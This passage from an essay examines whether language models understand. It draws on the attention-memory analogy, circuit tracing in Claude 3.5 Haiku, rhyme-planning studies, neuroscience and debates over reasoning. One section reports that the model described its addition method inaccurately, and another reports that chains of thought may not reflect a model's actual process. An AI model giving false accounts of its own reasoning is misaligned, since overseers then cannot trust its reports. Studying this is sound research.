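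If two keys have similarities to the query of 0.9 and 0.5, then with β = 10 their weights are in the ratio exp(9) to exp(5), which is exp(4), or about 55 to 1. With β = 25, the ratio is exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1.

### One formula from the other

Kanerva's memory also produces a weighted average, since each stored pattern counts in proportion to the number of locations it shares with the cue. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, showed that the two kinds of weight are nearly the same. They counted the possible addresses that lie both within the writing radius of a pattern and within the reading radius of a cue. For the closest patterns, which matter most, the count falls roughly exponentially with distance:

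overlap ≈ c₁ exp(−c₂ d)

The pattern's address and the cue differ in d bits, and c₁ and c₂ do not depend on d. Bricken and Pehlevan then translated distance into similarity. Strings of n bits that differ in d places correspond to vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 1 − 2d/n, so the cue with 200 wrong bits out of 1,000 has a similarity of 0.6 to its target, and unrelated strings have a similarity of about 0. The overlap is then proportional to exp(β × similarity), where β = c₂n/2. Dividing each pattern's overlap by the total over all the patterns gives softmax. The query corresponds to the cue, the keys to the addresses, and the values to the stored contents.

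This shows that a suitable β exists, but trained networks might use a very different one. Bricken and Pehlevan checked the β values in translation models that another group had trained on five tasks. Those models scaled their queries and keys to length 1 and learned β during training, reaching values between 10 and 25. A version of Kanerva's memory built to hold as many patterns as possible would need a β of about 35.5. The learned values fit better with a memory built to tolerate noisy cues, as one would expect for language.

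GPT-2 does not scale its vectors to length 1, so the check on it was rougher. Bricken and Pehlevan ran eight texts through two sizes of the model and inferred an effective β for each attention head from the highest score it produced. Almost all the values lay between 3 and 12, though the highest was 71. These are lower bounds, because another text might have produced a higher score.

Neither check is specific to Kanerva's memory. When one token in a thousand matches the query perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0, the match outweighs the others combined only if exp(β) is more than about 1,000, which requires a β of about 7. Any network that uses softmax to find one thing among a thousand will probably learn a β at least that large, whether or not it works like a memory in a brain.

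The match also depends on the vectors having the same length, which is only roughly true in ordinary transformers. In GPT-2, Bricken and Pehlevan found tokens with small attention weights but very long value vectors. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1, so a token's weight alone may not show how much it contributes.

Another difference is that Kanerva was modelling long-term memory, while attention retrieves only from the text the model is processing. Bricken and Pehlevan suggest that the transformer's feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers and hold about two-thirds of its weights, serve as the long-term store. They point to earlier work in which a network performed just as well when researchers replaced those layers with permanent keys and values.

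The stacking of layers in a transformer is harder to explain, because Kanerva's memory model gets its addresses and contents from outside, while a transformer has to learn its own in every layer after the first.

### Flies and cerebellums

The proposed counterpart in the brain is the cerebellum, which has a well-established role in fine motor control, rather than the neocortex, which people usually associate with reasoning and language. Kanerva compares the storage locations to small neurons called granule cells, and larger neurons called Purkinje cells add up the counters. A cat has billions of granule cells and only a small fraction are active at once, as the model requires. But each granule cell receives input from only three to five fibres, whereas a location in the model checks the entire address. Kanerva says the label "cerebellar model" is largely historical, because the people who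 developed such models noticed the resemblance afterwards.

Bricken and Pehlevan add that a structure in the fruit fly's brain, the mushroom body, has very similar wiring. They offer this as support, since it suggests that evolution has found the design useful more than once. But it is a problem for any argument from a shared retrieval rule to shared thinking, because the argument would apply equally to fruit flies and ChatGPT. The formula also isn't unique to Kanerva's model. Earlier researchers had derived attention from a modern version of the Hopfield network, another model of memory, whose symmetric connections are less biologically plausible.

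The result weakens the objection that attention is an engineering trick with nothing like it in nature. Brains recall things from partial or noisy cues, and at least one biologically plausible way of doing this leads to nearly the same arithmetic as attention. This gives some support to Somers's claims about association, but less to his claims about understanding.

Hofstadter's example of the newspaper reader shows a gap in the comparison with Kanerva's memory. For a model to get from the story to "ethnic cleansing", a phrase that never appears in the text, the story's vector has to match the concept's. Once the vectors match, retrieval is easy, and Kanerva's memory could do it. Producing matching vectors for similar situations described in different words is harder. A transformer does that with its learned weights and stacked layers, which the comparison doesn't explain.

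## Evidence from inside models and from brain research

To find out what a model's learned weights do, researchers record the numbers inside it while it works, then change some of them and see what happens. Most single units respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore built a more readable substitute for the feed-forward layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The substitute uses 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. Only a few features are active at a time, and a researcher labels each one by reading the passages that activate it.

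The team then traced which features strengthen or weaken which others as the model produces an answer. They call this network of influences a circuit. The circuit describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original Claude. To test it, they weakened some features or strengthened others in the original, a technique called steering, and checked whether the output changed as they expected from the circuit.

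Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The circuit had a step in the middle, in which features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and those combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it were repeating a memorised sentence about Dallas. The circuit also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, so the model was associating words and joining two facts at the same time.

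The way the model adds helps show whether training produces something like Chiang's calculator or just a collection of memorised sums. For 36 + 59, one part of the network estimated that the answer was near 92, while another computed that it ended in 5, because 6 + 9 does. Together they gave 95. The model had memorised the one-digit addition table, as people do. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the team swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence for Somers, because the model had learned a rule once and applied it even in text that looks nothing like arithmetic.

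When the team asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had learned to explain sums from people's explanations, separately from learning to do them. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

### Planning a rhyme

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team set out to show that Claude did not plan its rhymes, expecting it to write word by word and look for a rhyme at the end of the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

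Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed its wording and ended the line with "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", the line ended in "green", which no longer rhymed. The injection worked only at the line break.

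Lindsey and colleagues repeated the injections on a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the rest, either their method missed the plan or the model had not made one.

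The method has other limits. It gave the team satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes. The substitute model is an imperfect copy of the original. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attends to one earlier word rather than another. These limits are good reasons not to assume that Claude plans everything it writes. They cast less doubt on the rabbit example, because the team steered the real model and this changed what it wrote.

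### Other models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using a simpler method. They averaged a model's activity over many first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line. After a line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the "light" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the steering changed the middle of the line as well as the end.

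Maar and colleagues also deleted the first line and the last word of the second line, then had each model fill in the ending. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance would predict. The effects were weaker in small models, but they call this kind of planning universal.

That seems too strong for rhymes. For most of the models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line, the word the second line has to rhyme with. A model that improvised would look back at that word when it needed a rhyme, so steering there would change the ending even without a plan. The fill-in test has a similar weakness, since even an improvised ending has to fit its line. The results on ordinary questions are more convincing. Steering a model from the answer "eye" to the answer "heart" made it more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before it reached the noun, which is planning,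 though only a word or so ahead.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen say a model plans a word only if its representation of that word also shapes the words leading up to it. They studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When asked to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model had features for "accountant" that led it to write "an". In couplets, the larger models often settled on a rhyme early but did not build the line towards it. Near the end of the second line, they retrieved the sound they needed from the first.

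A model's activity at the line break can encode the coming rhyme without affecting which rhyme the model writes. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from this activity in the larger models they tested. They then replaced the activity with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples. The other models almost never did, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so size alone does not explain the difference.

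Two studies of small models found improvisation. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-2B the line about the carrot, and it replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Its features for "habit" had no effect on the output until the final word. The same model did plan in some programming tasks. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. In one of them, a word injected at the line break became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but it did not determine the rhyme. Jacopin thinks this limits how far Anthropic's finding extends but does not refute it.

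The studies suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned some of its rhymes and that small models mostly improvise theirs. All these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason why newer models might plan more. In next-token training, the model always gets the correct earlier words, so training barely penalizes it for setting up an ending badly. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the results of its own writing, so the model has to continue from any bad set-up it wrote. Companies typically train reasoning models this way, but none of these experiments tested the latest ones.

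### Planning and learning with a fixed network

Newport wrote that a deployed language model "doesn't plot or plan or learn". His reason was that the same unchanging network produces every word.

Newport was wrong about planning, at least for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A fixed network can still compute something new for each poem, and while it writes the second line it can attend to what it computed at the line break. Chess programs also plan without rewriting their code during a game. Newport would have a stronger case if he meant lasting aims of the model's own, because the plan to write "rabbit" is of no use after the couplet ends.

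He was right that a deployed model doesn't learn, in the sense that talking to it does not change its weights. It can pick up and use a new name or rule during a conversation, but it keeps nothing once that text is gone. This weakens Somers's argument less than it may seem, because some people with brain damage cannot form new long-term memories but can still follow and understand a conversation.

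### Faces, language and thought

Doris Tsao's brain research gives Somers some support. She and her colleagues found patches in the brains of macaque monkeys where most neurons respond mainly to faces. In 2017 she and Le Chang described faces with 50 numbers each, covering shape and appearance, and recorded about 200 neurons while monkeys looked at them. Each neuron responded more strongly as a face moved in one direction through this 50-dimensional space, and its response didn't change when the face moved at right angles to that direction. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the faces quite accurately from the neurons' activity.

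So a monkey's brain represents a face much as a language model represents a word, by its position in a space whose directions have meaning. This also compresses the image, replacing thousands of points of light with 50 numbers. But such a representation may not require understanding, since a phone with face recognition also turns faces into lists of numbers, and few people would say it understands its owner.

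The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko studies how the brain handles language, and sceptics have used her work against language models. Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, can still do arithmetic and solve logical problems. In healthy people, the brain areas that process sentences show little activity during such tasks. Fedorenko and her co-authors conclude that language "only reflects, rather than gives rise to" the sophistication of human thought, in a passage that the blogger rollofthedice2 quotes in *The Larger Language Mistake*.

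Benjamin Riley relied on this research when he argued in The Verge that better models of language are not a step towards thought. He added that taking language away from a language model leaves nothing. In a follow-up post he pointed out that some knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, is hard to put into words. He also argued that new ideas come from dissatisfaction with old ones, and that a model will remain "a dead-metaphor machine" because it can't be dissatisfied with its training data.

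Rollofthedice2 replies that a reflection has to correspond to what it reflects, so sentences carry information about the thoughts behind them. This argument shows that a model could learn about more than language from text, but not that any model has done so.

Anthropic's study has evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses many of the same internal features in different languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Most of the main features were active in all three languages, including those for smallness and for opposites, while separate features selected the language of the answer. When the team replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Features tied to one language were most common near the network's input and output, and the shared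 ones were in the middle.

That arrangement is a little like the one Fedorenko describes in people, where language is separate from what it expresses. The separation in the model isn't complete, because English still acts as a kind of default. But it answers Riley's main argument, because a model can learn everything from language and still do much of its processing with concepts that belong to no particular language. His point about bicycles is harder to answer.

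### Right answers and wrong reasons

Riley also predicted that humans would keep leading the way in changing how we understand the world. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős had posed decades earlier. The problem is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Steven Strogatz told Quanta Magazine that the solution connected two parts of mathematics in a way people had hardly tried. Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that AI reasons as people do, said she considered that creative. AI has since solved many more open problems, including those in Galchen's New Yorker article. These solutions count against both Riley's prediction and the parrot objection.

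Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a dispute over how reasoning models get their answers. These models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they reply. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University found that replacing correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones did not hurt a model's performance on a formal task. In another study, rows of dots worked in place of readable steps. Kambhampati suspects the models approximately retrieve text that looks like reasoning, and that the intermediate words help much as mumbling can jog someone's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons as a human would. He blames some well-known failures, reported by Apple researchers, on a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained.

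Kambhampati's results are a good reason not to read the chain of thought as a record of what the model did, but they don't show that the model did nothing sensible. Claude used a sound method to add 36 and 59, even though its description of that method was false.

Mitchell worries about the method itself. She tells the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading unconscious signals on the questioner's face, and that the horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Mitchell describes a similar case in which an AI system answered questions about scientific diagrams just as well when researchers left the diagrams out.

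Unsolved problems in mathematics are a good test of whether a model is a Clever Hans, because nobody knows the answers, so nobody can give them away. A model could still find a good idea by luck. Mitchell mentions an early program by Douglas Lenat that generated hundreds of mathematical ideas, mostly junk, and left people to find the good ones. The newer model, however, had to turn its idea into a complete proof. Bubeck dismissed the suggestion that proof-checking software had helped the model.

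This makes it hard to deny that the model understood the mathematics it used, at least in Somers's sense, but it doesn't settle whether the model understands other subjects as well. Mitchell points out that training on "everything" might be nearly possible for mathematics, since so much of it is written down, but clearly isn't possible for everything to do with being human.

### What people still do differently

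A child hears perhaps tens of millions of words before becoming fluent, while companies train large models on trillions, and the difference is still enormous in late 2026. In autumn 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", in a remark quoted by The Yale Review. Comparing word counts is somewhat unfair to the models, though, because on Baum's account evolution had done much of the child's learning in advance. A learner that needs far more words may also still come to understand the subject.

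Learning after training has improved mainly through workarounds. Chatbots can save notes about a user and reread them later, or look up recent facts, and companies regularly release retrained versions. But a chatbot that makes a mistake one day usually won't have learned from it by the next, whereas an apprentice plumber might.

The gap in physical experience between people and models has narrowed unevenly. Mitchell stresses that people seek out information, act on the world and care about the consequences. Models can now do some of this in software by writing a program, running it and correcting it when it fails. They can also take in pictures, as ChatGPT-4o did at the playground. Fixing the sprinkler took little more than a picture, because people have written a great deal about valves and Max was there to turn one. A model would have more trouble judging how hard he could force a stuck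 valve before it broke, which plumbers learn partly by feel.
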